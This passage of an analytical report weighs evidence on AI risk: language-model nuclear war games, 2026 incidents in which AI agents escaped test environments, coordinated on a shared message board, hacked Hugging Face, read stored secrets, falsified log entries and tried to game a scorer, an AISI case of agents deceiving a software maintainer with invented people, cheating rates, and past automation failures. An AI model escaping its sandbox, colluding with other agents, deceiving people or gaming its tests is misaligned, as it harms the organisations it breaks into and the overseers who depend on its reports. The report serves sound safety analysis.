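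Neither Payne nor Rivera and colleagues had people play the same games. Rivera and colleagues write that people in similar war games tend to be more cautious. Payne describes a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that directly compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario strongly affected the models.

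### Wars that started by accident

Only one of the three all-out wars in Payne's games was a deliberate choice, made by Gemini 3 Flash. The other two came from a rule that simulated mistakes and technical failures. Whenever a model made a nuclear-level move, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the game would replace it with a move one to three levels higher. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider campaign of nuclear strikes in another, and the rule turned both into all-out war.

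*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on LessWrong, complains that Payne's paper sometimes glosses over this. At one point Payne writes that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to escalate fully, although the paper makes clear elsewhere that the model did not choose to. The post also points out that these games ended immediately, so GPT-5.2 had no chance to respond after learning that the escalation was unintended.

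The criticism is fair, but the accidents may be the most realistic part of the experiment. An accident that raises a border skirmish by three levels still leaves people time to talk, but the same accident is fatal if a model has already escalated almost to the highest level. If each nuclear-level move carries a 10% risk of such an accident, ten moves carry a 65% risk of at least one accident (1 − 0.9^10). However, Payne invented the accident rates, so the games cannot show how likely an accidental war would be.

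### What the games measure

The best-known critique of Payne's experiment is *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) by Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who study nuclear conflict with human war games. They argue that games between language models show how the models behave but very little about how people would act in a crisis. They are not surprised that the models escalated. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons because a deterrent depends on being believed. Models are trained on those texts, but not on the more doubtful conversations that officials have in private.

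Payne anticipates part of this criticism. He calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and says nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. He also considers whether the Cold War setting simply prompted the models to act out a familiar story. He replies that each model played both sides, and that the three models behaved very differently in the same setting.

That is a good argument against the claim that the setting dictated everything, but the game may still have pushed all three models in the same direction. The rules awarded territory to whichever side escalated more, and a large enough lead won the game. A player that cared only about winning therefore had a reason to escalate, and no real cities were at risk.

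In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a game in which AI players controlled two nuclear powers with a border dispute and set their own aims. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They avoided war again when one side received extra battlefield nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

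League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come more from the game's objectives than from the models' training. They ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which explanation is right. Their players could also describe any move they liked, whereas Payne's had to choose from a menu. But their suggestion fits Payne's results, since he made one side in each game an aggressor pressing for advantage. If they are right, that is only partly reassuring, because although people can change a model's objective more easily than its training, a government in a real crisis would probably tell its AI to help it win.

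The newest results come from Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), published on December 3 with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It tested eight leading models on single decisions, using 151 scenarios written by experts, and collected about 380,000 answers. When asked how far to escalate a conflict, some models recommended a nuclear option about 23% of the time and others only 8%.

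These rates are far lower than Payne's 95%, but they count single decisions, whereas he counted whole games, which averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 8% chance of being nuclear, 92% of 31-decision games would include at least one nuclear decision (1 − 0.92^31). Real decisions in a crisis are not independent, and the two experiments offered different options, so the calculation shows only that a model that seems fairly restrained in single answers can still be dangerous over a long crisis.

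The models' answers were also inconsistent. When researchers asked the same escalation question five times, the models gave the same answer every time for only 43% of questions on average. Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The two countries face different dangers, which may justify the difference, but Scale AI warns that the test cannot separate such reasons from bias.

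### From a model's advice to a leader's decision

Scale AI reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Singer (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that the fear of AI launching the weapons distracts from more realistic threats. Slovic and Lin (2026) describe one such threat in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*. They think present AI systems could make war more likely by reinforcing leaders' blind spots, speeding up a crisis and overloading people with information.

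On this account, the harm depends on what people do with an AI's output. A leader can reject a bad recommendation, much as a Soviet officer in 1983 decided that a computer's warning of incoming missiles was false. But leaders who have only minutes to decide, or who have followed the system's advice safely for years, may not question it, and this passive loss of control would let a model's error start a war.

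None of these simulations had a human leader who could accept or refuse the advice, so they cannot show how often a leader would follow a bad recommendation. Researchers could test this by putting teams of officials through a simulated crisis, some with an AI adviser and some without, and planting the same mistake in the AI's advice each time. The officials would still know that no lives were at stake, so they might act differently in a real crisis.

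Militaries may also use such games to make plans, and the models' habits would then affect real decisions. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no war game run with language models should inform policy or crisis response without safety evidence that outsiders can check. He is especially concerned about games in which a language model also decides what happens next, because the model's output then determines both what a country tries and whether it works. Rivera and colleagues' simulation was partly of this kind, since GPT-3.5 described the consequences of each day's actions. Payne's fixed rules avoided that problem, but they rewarded escalation. Matlin would use the games to find faults in AI advisers, and a game that pushes a model towards war is useful for that purpose.

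## AI agents that broke into real systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Unlike the war games and test networks, which researchers designed so that AI could misbehave safely, this break-in was unplanned. Afterwards, Hugging Face examined its own systems, OpenAI published a technical report, and researchers from METR and another research group, Redwood Research, analysed the agents' messages and reasoning.

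### Two months of warnings

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI agent can find and exploit a weakness in software. OpenAI meant them to work in isolation from the internet and from each other, but they all installed software from the same internal server. According to OpenAI's report, on 12 May an agent in training could not reach a protein database it needed, so it left a note on the server asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board.

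| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first request for help | – |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team noticed at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared server | OpenAI staff investigated an alarm and advised that the test could continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | OpenAI took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
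| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | – |
| 9–13 July | Prepared and carried out the attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| 16 July | – | Hugging Face announced the breach without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19–21 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI responded to an alarm, stopped the test and linked its agents to the breach |

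OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The staff who investigated the June alarm found that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other systems. In early July, the leaders responsible for handling such incidents still did not know that the board existed or understand why the messages mattered.

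The rebuilt server came online on 6 July, and agents started a new board within 63 hours. OpenAI had repaired the weaknesses it knew about, and the old messages were gone. But OpenAI had trained the model that led the later attack during the weeks when agents were using the old board. Training had also rewarded agents for finding unofficial ways to cooperate. OpenAI thinks this probably made them more likely to use the server this way, and replacing the server could not undo the effects of that training.

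### How 700 agents joined in

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym that week. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by METR and Redwood investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), reports that about 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined.

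Some agents became coordinators and handed out work, which others divided up and passed on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with one coordinator. Agents with little chance of passing their own test volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin it, because the results might help other agents. The agents also duplicated work and got in each other's way, and Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the cooperation was useful.

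Hundreds of agents at OpenAI had separate assignments but faced the same obstacle, and they came to share a goal that nobody had given them. This weakens one reason to doubt Karnofsky's vast conspiracy, which is that copies working on separate short assignments seem to share no goal. The agents' shared effort did not last long. Many of their runs ended early on 12 July, including those of every central coordinator of the attack that the investigators had identified, and activity on the board dropped.

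The agents had administrator access to several groups of Hugging Face's computers less than 13 hours after first running a command on one of the company's machines, and about a day after first extracting information from one. According to Hugging Face's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 of their actions, the agents were inside its systems for roughly two and a half days. The company responded quickly compared with the median of about ten days, but too late to keep the agents from getting administrator access.

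### A better test score

Many of these agents had tasks they could not complete. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and the test's creators had warned that some might be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board if OpenAI gave them longer to reason.

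The agents were trying to get the automatic scorer to pass their work. OpenAI describes their attack on Hugging Face as a search for the answers to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the scorer worked, because many had already concluded that the tasks had no proper solution. Their account seems better, since it rests on a close study of some 1,300 records of what the agents did and thought.

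By 13 July the agents had found no general way to get an undeserved pass, so the attack did not achieve its purpose. They spent much of their effort trying to get past a check that OpenAI had never switched on, but that the research paper about ExploitGym had led them to expect. They could break into a well-defended company but misunderstood the rules of their own test, which fits the uneven abilities of limited AI.

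Both investigations trace the attack to the test, not to any larger ambition. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical, and joined because they thought it would help the other agents.

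### What the attack damaged and what recovery took

| Whose systems | What the agents did there | What investigators found unharmed | What recovery took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Ran commands on 41 machines; took credentials, some private data and four private collections of code | Public models, datasets and apps, and the software that the company distributes | Repairing the flaws, rebuilding machines, replacing credentials, hiring outside specialists |
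| OpenAI | Took administrator control of part of its research systems and read 956 stored secrets | Customer data and products | Removing 22 administrator accounts, rebuilding the affected systems, shutting down the main model |
| Other companies | Used one customer's rented machine and one user's storage account as staging posts | The companies' own platforms | Removing the files that the agents had left |

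The good news about Hugging Face's public models comes from the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which it published while still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. OpenAI's report later confirmed that agents had downloaded a large private file from one user's account.

OpenAI could stop the agents easily once it knew about them, because they were running on its own computers. Even so, about five and a half hours passed between the alarm on 19 July and the first steps to stop the test. During that time agents read the 956 secrets and created a new administrator account. By 23 July OpenAI had reports that the whole family of models behind the attack had been shut down, but on 29 July it found one more version and shut that down too. Copies spread across other people's computers would be much harder to find.

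Repairing the damage took longer than stopping the attack. On 19 July, agents running on a different model in a separate test found security keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. They did not need to have taken part in the first attack or to be able to repeat it. This is a real case of lifting containment too soon, which Gruetzemacher warns about.

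Some of the harm was also irreversible, because nobody can be sure of undoing a disclosure of private data. But people at both companies kept the power to make decisions throughout. Although the attack affected several organisations, it belongs at the lowest level of the scale of harm, a serious problem for one organisation.

Hugging Face also used AI agents in the recovery, to reconstruct what had happened from more than 17,000 recorded events. It says this took hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack code, so it had to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Safeguards against misuse can therefore delay defenders who need to respond quickly.

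### Other breaches disclosed that summer and autumn

ExploitGym is a hacking test, but an earlier breach in Australia suggests that agents can also break into systems when no one has asked them to hack. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines broke into a portal administered by the government agency Services Australia, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) reports that the agent opened both public and non-public files, in what may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

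The agent did not open anyone's medical records, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the country's network had not been compromised more broadly. But the government learned of the breach almost three months after it happened. OpenAI apologised for its slow response on 29 September, according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026). Three days later, ABC News published *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

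The harm in the first case seems small, but the delay in discovering the agent matters for whether such harm can be reversed. Until Australian officials knew that an agent had been in the system, they could not replace a stolen password or warn anyone whose details were in a file. If an agent had opened medical records in June, patients would have gone almost three months without knowing.

Constantin (2026) reports in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* that OpenAI had already disclosed two more test escapes on 5 August, including one in which an agent broke into a real website. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) write in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. According to The Decoder, METR says that the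 Anthropic agents, too, left their isolated environments to cheat on tasks.

An agent at Meta gave bad advice that led to the exposure of sensitive data, and this happened outside of any test. The agent did not break into any system, so the case is closer to a robustness failure than to loss of control.

### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AISI had a similar incident in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an accident during a routine test of hacking skills, though other reports sometimes call it a study that found unauthorised behaviour in 10 of 122 runs. AISI gave seven models a challenge on a simulated network. It deliberately left their internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, so the agents did not have to escape from anything.

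AISI counted 19 actions that agents took against real people or organisations, across ten of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, then invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no harm from any of the actions, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

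| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The 21% for Mythos 5 is not a reliable estimate of how often it would do this elsewhere. One agent took most of the 19 actions in a sustained effort, and it left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The runs therefore influenced each other, much as the agents at OpenAI did, and the nine runs may reflect only a few separate decisions to misbehave.

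AISI gives several reasons for what happened: the task was hard, mistakes in some of the instructions led agents to believe they could not solve it within the rules, and nobody had told them not to deceive people. But in some runs an agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly and still went outside it. AISI cannot yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

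The behaviour began on 25 July, and an alarm drew attention to it on 28 July. AISI then stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. It still needed help from GitHub, the website that hosted the software project, to remove what the agents had left there and notify the people they had contacted. As at OpenAI, detecting the agents and cleaning up after them took much longer than switching them off.

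### Whether weaker models misbehave more

Mythos 5 and the model that led the attack on Hugging Face were both very capable, but a much broader set of tests suggests that misbehaviour does not grow with ability. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave in its safety tests. For 20 models, it reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

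*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates that ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating here includes crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

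GPT-6.2 Astra is also one of the most capable models available, so a model can be both capable and well behaved. But the company that trains a model seems to matter at least as much as its ability, since the models with the seven lowest rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Models from the same company can also differ widely. Gray Swan measured 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Google released six days apart.

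A low cheating rate does not make a model safe if people use it heavily or if its rare lapses are serious. In 10,000 runs, a model that cheats 0.8% of the time cheats about 80 times, and one that cheats 62.8% of the time cheats about 6,280 times. If each of the second model's lapses costs £100 to fix, the total is £628,000. A single break-in by the first model that cost £1 million would be more expensive than all of those lapses combined.

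The type of task matters too. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models in an AISI test of hacking skills cheated, and that most would not admit it. Gray Swan used ordinary tasks and mostly later models, and either difference could explain its lower rates. OpenAI found that agents turned to forbidden methods more often on harder tasks, which suggests that the same model could look honest in an easy test but not in a hard one.

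Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating on small tasks is a warning about larger ones. This is plausible, but a model that rarely cheats on small tasks may still be unsafe on larger ones. The available evidence suggests that stronger models misbehave less often in everyday work than weaker ones, but can do far more damage when they do.

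### Misaligned agents or neglected security

OpenAI describes its agents' behavior as misaligned, meaning that they pursued something their makers did not intend. Its records support this description. OpenAI's review of the main model's training found that cheating and attempts to get into off-limits systems became more common as training went on, and that training sometimes rewarded them. One of the METR and Redwood investigators called the attack "a major warning shot", writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

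But the incident can also look like a failure of ordinary security, because a human intruder might have exploited any of the same weaknesses. OpenAI gave many agents the same login and did not act on the alarm in June. On 19 July its agents got further into its systems by using a publicly known flaw. Hugging Face users had left working credentials on the open internet, and Hugging Face's own systems could run commands hidden in data that strangers uploaded.

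The agents also found several previously unknown flaws, which better maintenance would not have fixed. Their numbers made this more likely, because defences that are adequate against one intruder may fail against many. If each agent has a 1% chance of finding a way through a company's defences and 700 agents search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9% (1 − 0.99^700). If the agents share a message board, the one that succeeds can tell the others how it got in.

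The AISI incident helps to separate the two explanations. Those agents had permission to use the internet and did not break out of anything, yet they still deceived real people, which is hard to blame on a missing repair. But AISI had not told them to leave people alone, and a clear instruction can make a large difference. In OpenAI's later experiments, the instructions and tools from its commercial coding product cut the tendency to break into other systems by more than a hundredfold.

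That result suggests the agents had no fixed drive to break into things. It also means much of the protection may come from text that a careless user could leave out. If one run in 100 would otherwise have led to an attempted break-in, a hundredfold cut would still leave about 100 attempts in a million runs.

The evidence fits a narrow kind of misalignment, in which agents pursued a task so persistently that they overrode limits they understood. Weak security then determined how far they got. This is active loss of control of the modest kind that Grace's arguments allow for, and it did not require agents to want power. The evidence also supports part of Kendiukhov's case for worrying about careless defenders, since people at OpenAI noticed the danger early and let the test continue.

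If poor security was the main cause, companies can prevent most such incidents with measures they already know how to take. OpenAI says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. However, OpenAI designed that monitoring with hindsight, and an alert helps only if somebody acts on it. If misalignment was the main cause, the same models will look for security gaps elsewhere, including at organisations with fewer security staff than OpenAI.

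### What incident records leave out

The Hugging Face attack is the best-documented of these incidents, but the record still has gaps. OpenAI set the period that Wijk and colleagues could investigate, and they concentrated on 7 to 13 July. They did not examine the earlier warnings, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response worked. For most of that, the public has only OpenAI's own account. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report, though Wijk and colleagues say the report notes every removal that was important to their conclusions.

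The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and more records than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. About 7% of the records also contained entries that the agents under investigation had falsified. The falsified entries that the investigators found were small experiments, but the investigators could not rule out having missed more convincing ones.

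Other incidents may never become public. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work in the breach, which OpenAI used only internally. The Decoder reports that METR, after documenting dozens more incidents in its own audit, asked AI companies to log them systematically and let outsiders investigate the worst.

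Published incidents are also a poor guide to how often agents misbehave. Most come from a few organisations that look for misbehaviour and are willing to disclose it, and many come from tests with the usual safeguards turned off. Records rarely show how many agents met the same obstacle and gave up. Reports could increase because agents are behaving worse, because more people are using them, or because organisations are searching their old logs more carefully, as OpenAI and AISI have been doing.

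Companies could estimate how many incidents they have missed by having two teams search the same logs independently. Suppose one team finds 20 incidents, the other finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's incidents, so it probably found about half of all incidents, which puts the total at around 30. Together the teams found 25 different incidents, so about five are still missing. The true number would be higher if some incidents were hard for both teams to find, for example if agents had hidden evidence of what they did.

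## Past failures of automated systems and how long recovery took

Known break-ins by AI agents are too recent for anyone to know their long-term effects. Older and much simpler automated systems have failed on a larger scale, and regulators, courts and researchers have had years to work out how long recovery took and what people lost permanently.

### Failures that took minutes

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour, an event now called the flash crash. According to the official account, quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), it started when an investment company used a program to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company set the program to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

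That rule works if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers, but in a panic, heavy trading can also mean that many traders are trying to sell. Volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, so the rule called for selling nearly eight times as fast, just as buyers were disappearing.

The contracts fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. Software at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and when trading resumed, their prices steadied and began to rise. Many individual shares were still falling, and some sold for a penny or less. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08 p.m., 36 minutes after the selling began.

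Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, did not cause the crash but made it worse. Other firms made it worse by ceasing to trade. Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, describes interviews with the firms involved by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets. Many firms had withdrawn because they couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data fault. Each firm's caution was reasonable, but together they left hardly anyone to buy. Shares in Procter & Gamble had already fallen 23% when buyers across the whole market failed to put up about $25 million for them, and the total fall reached 36%. The firms failed together because they had similar rules about when to stop trading, which can happen even without shared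 software.

Prices recovered, but some investors did not get their money back. According to the SEC, the exchanges cancelled only trades priced at least 60% away from the share's earlier price. Someone who sold a $40 share for $15 therefore got it back, but someone who sold it for $17 did not. *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure* (Schapiro, 2010), a speech by the head of the SEC, estimates that the crash triggered more than $2 billion of individual investors' stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once it falls below a set price. If those sales were at 10% below the day's closing price, the investors lost more than $200 million. Investors also withdrew money from share funds every week between the crash and Schapiro's speech four months later, though she acknowledges that they may have had other reasons.

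Explaining the crash took far longer than ending it. Berman says a dedicated team needed three months to assemble the share-trading records. Hugging Face's AI agents reconstructed a much smaller incident, a break-in at the company, within hours, so this part of recovery may be getting faster.

On 1 August 2012, an automated trading system failed at Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of American share trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a technician who did not copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades and stopped the function, and it never retested the function. The new code reused the switch that had once activated this function, so orders meant to activate the new code on the eighth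 server activated the old function instead.

The server received 212 customer orders and kept sending out trades for them. In 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, which left it holding billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares. It lost more than $460 million on them.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails about the error, but nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed those messages as alarms. While the system was still trading, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then began to make the same mistake as the eighth. Less than a year earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in a different software accident and had fixed only that particular fault.

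The losses pushed Knight close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Its parent company merged with another trading firm eleven months after the accident. Stopping the trades took less than an hour but did not restore the money or the firm's independence.

The security company CrowdStrike caused a much wider failure on 19 July 2024. Its software runs deep inside Windows, where a mistake can crash the whole computer, and it receives frequent updates about new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one type of update had 21 fields, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier updates had accepted anything in the last field, so the software never tried to read the missing value. The July update required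 a particular value there, so computers tried to read the missing one and crashed.

CrowdStrike's tests had also accepted any value in that field, and the company did not send the update to a small group of customers first. The faulty file was separate from the product's AI models.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was disproportionate because so many of these devices belonged to organisations that run critical services. DHInsights, which covers health technology, reports a study that detected disrupted services at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, or 34%. DHInsights also reports estimated losses of $5 billion to $10 billion for the 500 largest American companies.

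CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of its Windows installations were online again by 24 July and about 99%, close to the normal level, by 29 July. Repair took about 200 times as long as stopping the update. These percentages include installations that never crashed, so the share of affected machines still down on those dates may have been larger than they suggest.

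Repair was slow because computers that crashed on startup could not download a fix, so staff had to repair many of them by hand. If each of the 8.5 million machines had taken a technician 15 minutes, the work would have taken about 2.1 million hours, or more than 1,000 years of full-time labour. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs only on 22 July. Disputes over money lasted much longer. In a court case over the outage, an insurer says it owes United Airlines nothing because others have already compensated the airline in full (Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*).

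### Worms that outlived their repairs

Knight and CrowdStrike controlled the systems causing the harm, so each company could stop them as soon as it understood the problem. Nobody has that control over a program that copies itself across other people's computers.

Robert Morris, an American graduate student, released one of the first internet worms on 2 November 1988. He meant it to spread quietly. To avoid overloading a machine, the worm checked whether a copy was already running there. Morris worried that administrators would fake a running copy to keep the worm out, so he made it install itself one time in seven even when it found one. That rate was far too high, and copies piled up until the computers could do no other work.

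The Morris worm is usually estimated to have reached 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet, though nobody counted them properly. A friend of its author, Robert Morris, sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but the worm had slowed the network so badly that the message arrived too late to help. Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm and circulated fixes within about a day, but some institutions stayed offline for a week. The worm destroyed no files, so the permanent loss was mostly working time.

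Recovery was quick partly because the internet was small and expert administrators ran most of its machines. Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, infected millions of ordinary Windows computers. Estimates of the peak number vary widely, but many are around ten million. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw Conficker exploited about four weeks before the worm appeared.

Computers infected with the Conficker worm looked for new instructions at internet addresses that the worm generated each day. The early versions generated 250 a day, and a group of companies and researchers began registering those addresses before the worm's creators could. The creators then released a version that generated 50,000 a day, so the defenders had to coordinate with the organisations that manage internet addresses in more than a hundred countries. They largely succeeded in stopping the creators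 from controlling the worm, but this did not remove it from infected computers.

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015), by Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten, reports that nearly a million machines were still infected with Conficker six years after the defenders took over its addresses, and long after its creators had abandoned it. Countries with more unlicensed software had higher infection rates. Several governments had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but the centres made no visible difference.

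Conficker infections persisted partly because the worm blocked security websites and turned off automatic updates, so infected machines were the least likely to get the repair. It could also spread through USB sticks and by guessing weak passwords, so repairing the original flaw didn't always keep it out. Most owners noticed nothing wrong. Internet providers could see the infections, but some may have decided that a worm no one controlled didn't justify contacting customers.

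Conficker therefore provides a rough real-world estimate of the removal rate, which experiments on self-copying AI leave out. If the number of infected machines fell from ten million to one million in six years, it shrank by only about 3% a month, net of any new infections. Infections may persist long after a remedy exists, especially if the program draws little attention, though people would presumably work harder to remove one that was doing visible damage.

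The malicious program NotPetya did enormous damage as soon as it struck on 27 June 2017. It was a deliberate attack, which Western governments blamed on the Russian military. The attackers hid the program in an update to accounting software that many businesses in Ukraine used for their taxes. Once inside a network, it spread through a flaw for which Microsoft had released a fix 15 weeks earlier. It also collected passwords from each computer's memory and used them to log in to others, so one computer without the fix could expose a company that had installed it on all the rest.

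NotPetya scrambled the contents of disks and displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not help because the program kept no usable key. An American official later put the total damage at more than $10 billion. In Ukraine, NotPetya disrupted banks, hospitals, ministries and power companies on the same day. This comes close to the third step on the scale of harm, though most of these services returned within days.

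NotPetya spread through most of the networks it entered before anyone had time to stop it. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which its chairman said took ten days. NotPetya had also wiped all but one copy of the directory of users on Maersk's network. That copy survived by luck, because a power cut had taken the company's office in Ghana offline before the attack. Without it, rebuilding the network would have taken much longer.

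Maersk's chairman also said that shipping volumes fell by only 20% during those ten days, because staff handled the rest by hand. This manual work mattered at least as much as the technical repair, and it was possible because the staff still knew how to move containers without the computers.

### A scheme that ran for years after warnings

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the closest real case to the invented benefits office described earlier. From 2015 the government used it to look for welfare recipients who had earned more than they reported. The rules set benefits by the fortnight, but the tax office often knew only what someone had earned over a year, so the scheme divided annual income by 26. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging would make it look as if the student had earned A$1,000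 every fortnight, including the 13 with no income. The student would get a letter asking for an explanation, followed by a bill if they had no old payslips to prove otherwise.

Government staff previously checked such mismatches. Automation moved that work to the recipients and raised the number of cases from roughly 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week at its height. The scheme unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

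The warnings started early:

- **2014:** government lawyers advised that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law.
- **Early 2017:** newspapers reported many false debts, and the national ombudsman began an investigation.
- **March 2017:** a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The ruling was unpublished and did not bind other cases.
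- **November 2019:** the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded in the Federal Court that a debt raised this way was invalid.

The scheme therefore ran for more than four years and ended about five years after the first legal advice. A minister could have ended it on any day, and there was no technical obstacle to doing so. In Kendiukhov's terms, most of the people who noticed the problem lacked the power to stop it, and those who had the power were counting on the savings.

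Repairing the harm took even longer. The government announced refunds in 2020, and a court approved a settlement in 2021 that included A$112 million in compensation. In 2025, ten years after the scheme began, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. By then a royal commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, had described Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. Refunds could not undo those deaths or the years other people had spent in fear of debt collectors.

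In the flash crash, prices fell so fast and so obviously that software at the exchange halted the fall automatically. Robodebt's harm was harder to notice because it built up letter by letter, officials already suspected the recipients of cheating, and each recipient saw only their own bill.

### Doctors who found fewer growths

Ending Robodebt was possible partly because people could still assess a debt properly. AI may weaken such skills. For example, Bengio and colleagues cite a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* that found a 6% fall in detection.

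In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but still did some examinations without it. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with unaided examinations from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

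| Examinations | Patients examined | Patients with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

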